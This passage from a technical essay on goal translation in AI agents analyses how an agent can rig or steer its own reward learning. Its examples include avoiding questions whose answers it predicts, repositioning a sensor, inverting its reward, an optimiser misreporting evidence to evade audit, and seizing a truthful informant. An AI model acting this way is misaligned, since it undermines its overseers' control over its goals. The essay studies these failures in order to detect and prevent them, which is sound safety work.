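P(s | w) = exp(β V(s, w)) / Z(w).

V(s, w) is how well a robot that pursued s in the designer's setting would do, judged by w. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have stated.

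Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate goal from gaining probability just because it is easy to satisfy. Suppose the designer could have stated "lamp on" or "lamp off", and stated "lamp on". One candidate for the true goal gives 10 to "on" and 0 to "off". The other gives 20 to every state. Let β be 0.2 and let both candidates start at one half. Without Z(w), the first scores e² ≈ 7.4 and the second e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the second gets 88 per cent of the probability. With Z(w), the first scores 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) = 0.88. The second scores 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6) = 0.5, because "lamp off" would have served it equally well, and its share drops to 36 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that, under their inference, a reward does not become more probable merely because it is higher for every course of action.

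The calculation requires the agent to know which other rewards the designer could have stated, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. If ten alternatives led to darkness instead of one, the easy candidate's share would fall from 36 to 18 per cent. A list of alternatives drawn up after the fact could therefore change the result.

"Inverse Reward Design" includes an experiment that closely resembles the two lamps. A simulated robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may head for the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats rewards based on either sensor as equally good fits to the designer's choice. It plans for the worst case among the likely rewards, so it goes to a target that both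 sensors recognise, much as the agent with two lamps lights both. It entered the lava cells less often than the literal robot did.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the stated reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. Such a classifier forces each new thing into an old category before the robot evaluates it. Goal translation carries the same risk if the agent stores its record only in its old model's terms.

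Planning for the worst case also requires a common zero point. Under "A lit" and "B lit" with the original costs, the best worst-case plan is to light both lamps. Subtracting 10 from every utility under "A lit" would not affect the agent's choices if that were its only goal. When the agent compares the two readings, however, the subtraction always makes "A lit" the worse case, so the best plan becomes lighting only A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points and found that the average result in the training environment worked best. That choice also suits a value-blind rule, because later changes in the agent's circumstances don't affect it.

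The method has other limits. A cautious robot avoids unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava. The model of the designer's mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic biases. The inference also can't find the true goal unless something close to it is among the candidates.

### Evidence and payoff

An agent can use ease as evidence without choosing a goal because it is easy. The evidence concerns how hard each reading looked to the owner when setting the goal, whereas attainable value depends on the agent's present circumstances. If someone swaps the lamps' difficulty the next day, attainable value changes but the evidence doesn't, so the posterior for B stays at 0.86 and the rule passes the blindness test. The swap has to come after the owner sets the goal, because changing what the owner saw at the time would change the evidence and should change the answer.

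The designers also have to fix the probabilities beforehand. If an agent learns which lamp takes less effort and only then decides whether "lamp on" was a request for a change or a standing instruction, it can choose a probability of either 0.86 or 0.4 for B, and both follow from a correct use of Bayes' rule.

When the probabilities are fixed, a reading's ease can be evidence against it, which never happens in interpretation shopping. Testimony can also favour the harder reading, as when someone tells the agent in Armstrong's work that the moral value is the hard one.

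### When the optimiser supplies the estimates

The interpreter has to find out how easy each reading looked to the owner, and this may take planning. In inverse reward design, computing Z(w) means working out how a robot would behave under every reward the designer might have stated. The optimiser is the obvious part of the agent to use for this, since it already makes plans, but it will also have to satisfy whichever reading is chosen.

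Even an honest optimiser can reintroduce payoff into the translation. If it reports how hard lamp B is to light today as the owner's estimate, the posterior will change whenever that difficulty does, although the owner may have known nothing about it. A dishonest optimiser that would rather pursue "A lit" could report that the owner saw A dark and B lit, which would lower the posterior for B from 0.86 to 0.14. The prior, the fixed probabilities and the arithmetic would all be unchanged, so an audit of the formula would find nothing wrong.

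A tester can catch the honest error by asking the optimiser the same question about the past under different present costs and checking that its answers don't change. This test won't catch an optimiser that tells the same lie every time, so the interpreter also needs evidence that the optimiser didn't produce, such as the photograph or the owner's account.

If no such evidence exists, the interpreter must decide whether to use the report at all. In this example, choosing the reading that seems likelier given the report is right 86 per cent of the time if the report is true and 14 per cent of the time if it is reversed. A fair lottery that ignores ease is right half the time, so the report is worth using only if it is more likely to be true than reversed. A careless witness would easily meet that condition, but an optimiser that benefits from reversing the report may do so whenever it can.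 In that case strict blindness is the better policy, even though it discards real evidence.

### Readings that leave nothing to pursue

A goal can also become pointless after its owner sets it, because the new model seems to contain nothing the goal refers to. Arbital gives the example of people who value warmth in the world for its own sake. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people conclude that heat does not exist, so they have nothing left to value. Others conclude that heat is this motion, that warm water is as warm as ever, and that they should value the motion as they valued warmth. Arbital calls the second response rescuing the utility function.

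Both responses are consistent. An agent that has erased its concern for warmth doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to. An agent that values the motion of particles is equally content with its goal. Only an undecided agent feels any tension, and its desire to be coherent gives it no reason to choose one response over the other. To argue for the rescue, Arbital first observes that "there is no such thing as heat" contains a hidden value judgment that only heat basic to physics could matter. The discovery itself doesn't imply this. Arbital then appeals to the intuitions of undecided people, who should find it unreasonable to value nothing because the lowest level of the universe doesn't match their mental picture of it.

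An owner who believed that heat was basic would have thought "basic heat" and "heat, whatever it consists of" equally achievable, and would have been equally likely to set the goal under either reading. Evidence about the owner therefore doesn't settle which reading was meant. The designers themselves have to choose the second reading, which rescues the goal, and build that choice into the rule.

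Whether this breaks blindness depends on which readings the rule excludes. Suppose no state in a new model clearly counts as the old "on" or "off", and the candidate readings include one that gives every state 0 and another that gives every state 10. Neither gives the agent any reason to act. A shopper would avoid the first but prefer the second to "A lit", because its attainable value is 10 rather than 9. A rule that excludes every constant reading would exclude both. Such a rule uses the translated utilities but not costs or starting states, so it is value-blind, though not goal-blind. It is also easy to evade, because a reading that gives 10 to every state except a very improbable one is not constant.

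A stronger rule, which rejects any reading that leaves the agent with nothing to do, isn't value-blind. If lamp A is stuck on, "A lit" requires no action, so the rule would replace it with another reading because of the agent's present circumstances. An agent that disliked "A lit" could get rid of it by jamming the switch on. The rule would also prevent an agent from ever finishing a task, since success would be a reason to look for a new goal.

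When the rule rejects an empty reading, the agent needs a substitute, and choosing one gives it another chance to pick whatever suits it. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants orange juice when the refrigerator has none, and asks whether you should bring lemonade instead. The person's beliefs explain why they asked for orange juice, but the best substitute depends on why they wanted it. An agent that brings whatever drink is nearest is again choosing for its own convenience. The substitute therefore has to meet the same value-blind criteria as the original reading.

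The closest match in the new model may be the wrong substitute too. Suppose people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value that fluid. Its closest match in modern physics might be electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feelings about warmth people had before they adopted the false theory, but leaves open how far back to go in general. One policy keeps people's explicit moral theories unless that would stretch them enormously, and another keeps only their intuitions. Arbital considers both policies consistent, so if the designers don't choose one, the agent will be free to choose for them. For an artificial agent with no earlier feelings, the nearest equivalent is to return to the owner's original words and reasons.

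An agent could also leave the value of a puzzling state undefined. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* notes that people's values seem to return "I don't know" for some situations, and asks how to calculate expected utility in those cases. An agent that replaces "I don't know" with zero has discarded the value without deciding to. The diamond maximiser does something similar when it gives every nuclear universe the same score.

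People who make this mistake can often recover. As Arbital observes, they cannot rewrite their own minds, so someone who decides that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and may be talked out of that view. An agent that overwrites its utility function with a constant has no such feelings left and no reason to look for the original function. It can recover only if its designers have kept a copy and the means to restore it.

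## Testing whether an agent can steer a blind rule

A rule that passes the test for blindness can still give an agent the easy reading if the agent controls the evidence. Suppose the designers of the two-lamp agent tell it to match the old lamp to whichever new lamp its light sensor detects more often. To apply the rule, the agent lights each lamp alone a few times and counts how often the sensor registers "bright". The designers haven't specified whether the sensor should stand on the shelf near lamp A or the one near lamp B, so the agent can choose. It then builds a model in which the sensor responds mostly to the nearer lamp, and the rule returns "A lit" if the sensor is near A and "B lit" if it is near B.

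The rule never uses the lamps' costs, so it returns the same reading if a tester swaps the costs and gives it the same sensor reports. But an agent that can predict both results will compare an attainable value of 9 for "A lit" with 7 for "B lit" and put the sensor near A. If the tester swaps the costs before the agent chooses a shelf, the agent will put the sensor near B.

Research on agents that learn their goals from people has analysed this kind of steering in detail. It does not cover translation between world models, so applying its results to the lamps is an extrapolation.

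### Cake or Death

Armstrong used an example called "Cake or Death", after a sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, so death is the easier goal. Before acting, it can ask which goal is correct, and it will fully accept the answer.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which put one cake at 0.5 × 1 and three deaths at 0.5 × 3. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths, so the expected utility of asking is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for a utility of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will hold when that outcome occurs. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so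 the agent asks.

This remedy doesn't stop the sophisticated version. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking even though it can predict the answer. If cakes were the easier goal, with three cakes possible or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. The agent would then give up other things it valued to get the answer confirmed.

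An agent that translates a goal can behave in the same way. Suppose it gives "A lit" and "B lit" equal weight until an experiment decides between them, and it can already predict that the experiment will favour B. If lighting B reduces the agent's score by 7, the most it can get under "B lit" is 3. With equal weights it can light A alone and get 5 − 1 = 4, so it will not run the experiment, even if doing so would not reduce its score.

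Armstrong's first condition for preventing this is conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

The left side is the average probability that the agent expects to give u after taking the action. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner satisfies the same equation for factual beliefs, because its current belief already accounts for what it expects to learn. The condition allows the agent to learn, so an answer can move the probability of "cake" from one half to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers those two results equally likely. The condition rules out the sophisticated version, where the agent is certain of the answer but keeps its values evenly split.

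However, an agent can satisfy this equation and still avoid learning. Suppose it is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death. It can produce three units of one or one unit of the other, and will find out which is easier to produce before it acts. It expects to produce three units of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it whether the moral value is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear that it is the hard one. If it listens, it will produce one unit of the right thing, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to listen. The equation still holds because the situation is symmetric, so cake and death each have an expected probability of one half whether or not the agent listens.

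Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

If the agent knows it would hear that the hard option is right, then given the fact "death is easy" it must already assign death a probability of zero, so refusing to listen no longer helps. Armstrong had no general method for building agents that meet this condition, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited the facts it covers.

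### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, turns these ideas into two properties of a learning process. Given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations, the process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, which serves here as a utility function. The agent is also uncertain which environment μ it is in. An environment specifies how likely each observation is after any sequence of actions.

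A process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), fixed by the environment alone, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they do not appear in P(R | μ), so they can't change the goal it is trying to discover.

Unriggability is a weaker property and concerns averages. After a history h, the average reward function is

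e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R.

A process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's history, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever the agent does next. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian reasoner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

The running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer. The reward function for becoming a banker yields 10 and the one for becoming a doctor yields 1. The learning process is the same throughout, but its classification depends on the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

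| What the child believes | Can the choice of parent change the expected goal? | Can it change the goal in some possible world? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | No | Yes | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

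If the parents agree on the child's career, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. But a child who knows they disagree chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

When the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child's learning process cannot be uninfluenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that the banker's reward function is correct, while this world is still possible. An uninfluenceable process would therefore have to make "banker" correct in this world with probability 1. If the father says "doctor", the same reasoning requires "doctor" to be correct in this world with probability 1, which is a contradiction.

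In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceability is like a treatment having no effect on any individual, and unriggability is like a treatment having no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

In the lamp example, the two shelves are like the two parents. The agent knows that one shelf leads to "A lit" and the other to "B lit", so the process is riggable. It would be uninfluenceable if one fact determined both results. For example, the rule could match the old lamp to whichever new lamp stands on the old lamp's mounting, and the agent could learn which one does by inspecting the screws or reading the installer's notes.

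### Exploiting a process that is fair on average

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses a chess example to show why unriggability is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward function normally gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may choose to invert the reward functions without changing which side it will play. Either way, it has an even chance of getting the function that rewards a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent inverts the functions, it is rewarded when its opponent wins. It chooses to do so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

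Goal translation allows the same trick. Suppose a tag on one lamp's cable marks it as the old lamp, and the tag is equally likely to be on A or B. The lamp that starts with the tag always has a stiff switch. Lighting it subtracts 3 from the value, while lighting the other subtracts 1. A rule that reads the tag yields an attainable value of 10 − 3 = 7. If the agent moves the tag to the other lamp before looking, the rule yields 10 − 1 = 9. The chance of "A lit" is one half in both cases. Armstrong's stronger condition detects the manipulation because, once we know which lamp had the tag at the start, moving it changes the probability of "A lit" from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

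*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that this balance is usually unstable. When the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child has no reason to prefer one parent's answer. If it then finds its mother's diary, and the diary raises the probability that she will say "banker" to 0.8, asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. This true information has made the process riggable. An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness. If the parents have agreed on an answer in advance, a diary that reveals the mother's answer also reveals the father's.

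The 2020 paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives each observation the same probability and each history the same average reward function as the original. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already chosen a career for the child and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same probabilities as when the parents answer independently, but the goal now depends on one fact the child cannot affect.

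This theorem is of limited help to designers because the chess agent's optimal behaviour is the same in the equivalent uninfluenceable process, so it still inverts its reward. To fit that behaviour, the enlarged set must include environments where the coin would land differently if the agent inverted. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, acknowledges that some of the added environments may be impossible.

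The reward functions can be strange too. In one of the paper's equivalent processes for the independent parents, the reward function for the world where both say "banker" is 1½ times the banker's function minus half the doctor's. A similar mixture for the lamps would value lighting only A at 15 and lighting only B at −5, a reading no one would have proposed. A designer who wants protection from steering therefore has to check that the goal depends on a real fact about the world, not just that some mathematical description makes it uninfluenceable.

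### Giving up utility to choose a goal

An agent may accept a penalty to steer its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* returns to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and adds a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under either reward function. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father and becoming a doctor yields only 1. Yet under either reward function, the child would have done better to ask the father and then choose the same career, which avoids the penalty.

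The same can happen with the shelves. Suppose moving the sensor to the shelf near A lowers the agent's score by 1.5, while using the shelf near B doesn't lower it. The agent still chooses the shelf near A, because 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 exceeds the 7 it would get from "B lit". Using the shelf near B and then lighting A would have scored 1.5 higher under both "A lit" and "B lit", but the rule would then have made the agent value lamp B.

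The paper defines sacrificing reward with certainty as following a policy whose every possible result is worse than every possible result of some other policy, for all the reward functions that the process could select. An agent that optimises an unriggable process never does this. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each function with another while preserving mixtures, so an equal mixture of two functions becomes an equal mixture of their replacements.

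The theorem implies that the structure of a riggable process does not prevent an agent from sacrificing reward, so whether the agent does so depends on its particular reward functions. The child without the penalty, for example, sacrifices none. Translation replaces the reward functions but often leaves the learning process in place, so a process that caused no loss under the old functions could cause one under the new ones.

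### The gridworld experiments

The paper tested these ideas in a simulated world of 12 squares, in three rows of four. The agent starts with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Its father is one square to the west, and its mother is two squares to the east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every move. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

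The first parent the agent visits tells it which reward function to follow. Until then, it gives the two functions equal weight. The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose correct reward function is always the one the mother would state, whether or not the agent visits her. They trained both with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent can learn.

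| What the parents will say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by the goal it ends up with | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walks to the mother and back before it collects the money. It can already predict her answer, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears her, so it makes five moves instead of one. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

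When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. It keeps its goal evenly split and takes the money, which it values at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). Judged by either parent's answer, it scores −0.1.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. It expects 9.7 or 0.7 depending on the answer, an average of 5.2. But in half the cases the mother would have disagreed, and by her standard the agent collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Averaging 5.2 and −0.3 gives 2.45.

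When the parents always agree, the two agents behave identically. The counterfactual agent also visits the father, since his answer is good evidence of what the mother would say. An agent learning through an uninfluenceable process can therefore still choose the most convenient source of evidence, but this choice does no harm because every reliable source indicates the same goal.

These experiments are small demonstrations of behaviour the theory predicts. Some of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the researchers had treated the father's answer as correct instead, the standard agent that visits him would have scored 5.2 rather than 2.45. The pointless visit, however, wastes moves whichever career is right.

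### Honest experiments with slanted results

The agents above can predict what they will learn from each source. An agent can also steer a rule with an experiment whose result it can't predict, even if it reports that result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this works between people. A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome.

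An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and when it does, the probability of guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of the time, despite reasoning perfectly and knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Bayes' rule requires the judge's probability of guilt to average 0.3, but it doesn't determine how often that probability reaches 0.5.

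A translation rule that adopts the most likely reading has the same kind of threshold. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a model in which the old lamp was A and 0.7 to one in which it was B. The agent can skip experimenting, run a decisive experiment, or run a slanted one with the same probabilities as the prosecutor's investigation. An exact tie is settled the way the experimenter prefers, as in the courtroom. The alternative rule weights the two readings by their probabilities.

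| Experiment | How often the likeliest reading is right | Expected attainable value if the agent adopts the likeliest reading | Expected attainable value if it weights the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 7 | 6 |
| Decisive | 100% | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Slanted | 70% | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4 |

An agent that will adopt the most likely reading prefers the slanted experiment, although the result is no more accurate than with no experiment. The slanted experiment changes the only kind of error from lighting B when the old lamp was A to lighting A when it was B, which is cheaper. An agent that weights the readings prefers the decisive experiment. Weighting makes the goal depend only on which model is true, so the process is uninfluenceable and the agent gains only by learning more.

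Thresholds also cause trouble when a rule requires certainty. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out from two guards, one of whom always lies, whether people want cake or death. Its rule is to work out which guard tells the truth and, once it is sure, to ask that guard and accept the answer. If the AI is nearly sure and expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating before it is certain, or use the delay to gain control of the truthful guard. Under a simpler rule, the AI asks a guard at random and believes the answer. This is a proper learning process in the technical sense, because the answer depends on facts the AI did not choose, but the answer will be wrong half the time.

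An agent's own ignorance limits steering in one situation. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that can't foresee what would make it abandon its view of the world. For each action a, the agent has only an estimate ξ(a) of how likely a surprise is, and a single guess v* at what such a surprise would be worth. The value of an action is

ξ(a) v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value expected under the agent's current beliefs).

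Before it discovers the second lamp, an agent like this can't plan to end up with "A lit", because it has no concept of lamp A. It could still seek or avoid surprises in general. If its present plans are worth 6 and it guesses that a new world model would be worth 8, an action with a 10 per cent chance of surprise is worth 6.2 rather than 6. But once it has the new model, it can predict where each shelf will lead, so ignorance no longer prevents it from steering the translation.

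### How to test for steering

The original test for blindness held the evidence fixed and changed the costs. A test for steering has to hold the world fixed and change how the agent investigates it. A tester can copy one simulated world several times, have the agent run a different experiment in each copy, and compare the readings that the rule returns. If two experiments are each conclusive but give different readings, as happens with the shelves, the process is influenceable.

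An agent that chooses to learn less will remain less certain, which alone isn't evidence of influence. The tester therefore also needs to average the readings over many worlds, drawn in the proportions the agent expects. If the average depends on the experiment, the process is riggable. Adopting the likeliest reading is riggable in the example above, because "A lit" comes up in 30 per cent of worlds with the decisive experiment and 60 per cent with the slanted one. Repeating the comparison after giving the agent one more true fact, like the mother's diary, will expose processes whose averages matched only by coincidence.

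The tester must repeat the whole procedure whenever the agent gains a new ability. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that learns whether a user knows a password by asking for it. If the bot can send only that question, it learns a fact about the user, but once it can send any message, it can tell the user the password and then get the correct reply. Similarly, a rule that relies on the sensor may be safe while the sensor is bolted to the wall but become riggable when the agent gains an arm that can move it.

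### The evidence the agent would have found

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains this with three instructions to a new agent:

- If the agent is to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change the past.
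- If it is to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the reward itself.
- If it is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now had nobody switched it on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

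Formally, the designers choose a default policy π. For each environment μ, they work out which histories π would produce and which reward functions the original process would select after each of them:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

The standard depends on the default policy and the environment, not on what the agent does. In the gridworld, the default policy was to move east three times, which leads to the mother, so her answer became the standard.

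For the lamps, the designers could define the goal as the reading the rule would return if the agent left the sensor in place and lit each lamp ten times. The agent would then gain nothing by moving the sensor, and would not need to run this default experiment if it could predict the result with less effort.

The construction needs defined terms and a well-chosen default, since a poor default fixes a poor goal just as firmly. The paper notes that a process based on asking a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", but doesn't address how to define them. Translation makes this problem more serious because the default policy may itself refer to things in the old model. An instruction to light "the lamp" ten times is ambiguous when there are two lamps. The safest terms are those that don't change with the model, such as sensor symbols and motor commands like "move east three times",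 which de Blanc's method also relies on. But a fixed list of commands can't adapt to what the agent finds, so it may produce an uninformative experiment in a world the designers didn't expect.

The 2020 paper also offers a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the selected reward functions so that their average no longer depends on the agent's actions. This can leave the agent with an odd incentive. Suppose one experiment always returns "A lit" and another is equally likely to return "A lit" or "B lit". If the first is the default, the repair changes the second experiment's "A lit" to 1½ times "A lit" minus half of "B lit", and its "B lit" to half credit for each. The average is still "A lit". But the agent can attain 14 under the first mixture and 6 under the second, for an average of 10, compared with 9 from the default experiment. It therefore prefers the second experiment,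 even though neither of the corrected results is "A lit".

Armstrong's 2015 paper took a different approach, value-change indifference, which removes the agent's incentive to steer the learning process without changing the process itself. When the agent changes its goal, it subtracts the utility it expects to get from the new goal and adds the utility it would have expected from keeping the old one. Choosing "A lit" then yields 9 − 9 plus a constant, and choosing "B lit" yields 7 − 7 plus the same constant, so the agent has no reason to prefer either shelf. These corrections don't affect which plans are best once the agent has adopted a reading.

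But indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the evidence. If placing the sensor near A saves a little effort under its current goal, the agent will put it there. It will give up anything it might value later for a slight gain now. The translation then depends on what was convenient, even though nobody was trying to get a particular translation. Fixing the experiment in advance would prevent this.

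### Later work on goals that can shift

Several recent papers assume that steering can't happen. Many of them study assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preferences to change from one round to the next but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so the assistant's actions can't influence them.

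*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats the user's goal as a hidden quantity and has the agent weigh the benefit of a question against the effort of reading and answering it. Such an agent may decline to ask because a question is tedious, but not because it dislikes the likely answer. This depends on the agent's model of how users respond. If the wording of a question can change what the user wants, the model omits the effect that a tester needs to find.

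*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies when it is rational for an agent to refine its own values. It notes that the usual guarantees about the value of information fail in strategic settings, where the state of the world is not independent of the agent's choices. Cake or Death shows a similar failure for goals. Free information normally can't make an agent worse off by its own estimate, but it can if receiving the information changes what the agent wants.

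*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a method closer to the counterfactual construction to build goals that let an agent accept later updates. The agent has two versions of each action, one that rejects an update to its goal and one that accepts it. Both versions receive the reward expected under the original goal from the rejecting version, and accepting adds a small bonus. The agent therefore accepts, however hard the new goal is to satisfy. It also receives its whole reward immediately and places no value on later rewards, which removes its motive to preserve the old goal.

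The problem is much harder if preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models AI systems that affect what their users want, and compares eight definitions of alignment. Every definition either tends to permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Translation can sometimes avoid this difficulty because the owner set the old goal in the past. An agent can lose or damage the evidence of what the owner meant, but it can't change what the owner meant at the time. If the rule instead relies on asking the owner what they want now, the agent regains its influence, because the answer may depend on what the agent has said and done since.

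## Fixing the rule in advance

Even an agent that cannot influence the evidence can end up with an easy reading if someone chooses the rule after seeing what each rule returns. Suppose "A lit" and "B lit" tie, and the designers can break the tie by alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, both of which are value-blind. At the original costs, alphabetical order gives "A lit", with an attainable value of 9, and reverse order gives "B lit", with 7. Swapping the costs swaps these values, so a designer who picks the order after learning the costs can always get 9, as a shopper would.

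### What the designers have to settle

The criterion includes details that are easy to leave open, such as the measure of divergence, the list of features, and the probabilities that link an owner's request to what the owner meant. The designers also need to decide when the record closes, or the agent could keep collecting observations until an easy reading happened to be ahead. They have to fix the names or lottery numbers that settle ties, and the search's random seeds, number of runs and stopping rule. They can test the rule by asking whether another team, given only the written rule, the record and the new model, would arrive at the same reading.

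The designers also need to set a maximum divergence, because even the best available reading may still be a poor match. De Blanc's corridor maps have a total divergence of about 6.9 over 27 columns of probabilities, or about 0.26 per column. A limit on the total would reject larger models just for having more columns, so a limit on the average makes more sense. But an average can hide one very bad column, so the designers may also want a limit on each column.

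If no reading passes, the agent needs a fallback, which can give it an incentive to influence which readings pass. Suppose the rule would return "both lit", worth 6, but the agent falls back on "at least one lit", worth 9, when nothing passes. The agent then gains 3 by describing the new model so badly that every match fails. If the fallback is instead to switch off and wait for instructions, worth 0, the agent has an incentive to make a poor match pass. The designers can't remove both incentives by choosing a better fallback, so they also have to keep the agent from influencing the score.

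They can make these commitments in advance by translating the goal into many models, or by fixing only the procedure that will translate it. They might also hope that the agent will hold itself to the rule.

### Translating into a whole family of models

De Blanc imagines an agent that spreads its belief over many models. The programmer might describe these compactly as a parametric family, a set of models that differ only in the values of a few numbers. The programmer writes utilities for one model, and the system translates them into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. For example, the family might contain every corridor from 4 to 100 squares long. When the agent learns that its corridor has five squares, it already has utilities for them, so there is no crisis to resolve.

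If U_μ is the translated utility function for model μ, the agent scores a history h of actions and observations by

u(h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) U_μ(h).

The agent's actions can change what it learns about the corridor, but not the utilities assigned to each length, so the goal is uninfluenceable. De Blanc's maps also provide the common scale required for the sum, because an average of old utilities always stays within their range.

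The designers can also inspect the translations and catch absurd ones before the agent acts. But inspection would also let them choose a rule because they like its results, so they should fix the rule before they look at any translations and record the reason for any later change.

The family of corridors is small. Maps in both directions between the original corridor and the 96 longer ones have about 40,000 entries in total. But the corridors differ only in length, so the family doesn't include one with a side door, and the table has no utilities for one. De Blanc also suggests replacing the family with a single large model in which only some states have utilities, and having the agent generalise to the rest. The designers would then have to fix the rule for generalising.

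### Fixing only the procedure

If the designers can't list the possible models, they can write a program that takes any model and returns a utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result a model-based utility function. Let λ(h_m) be the model that best explains the agent's history up to time m, allowing for how plausible each model was beforehand. The agent scores a possible future history h by

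u(h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h),

where proc is the fixed program.

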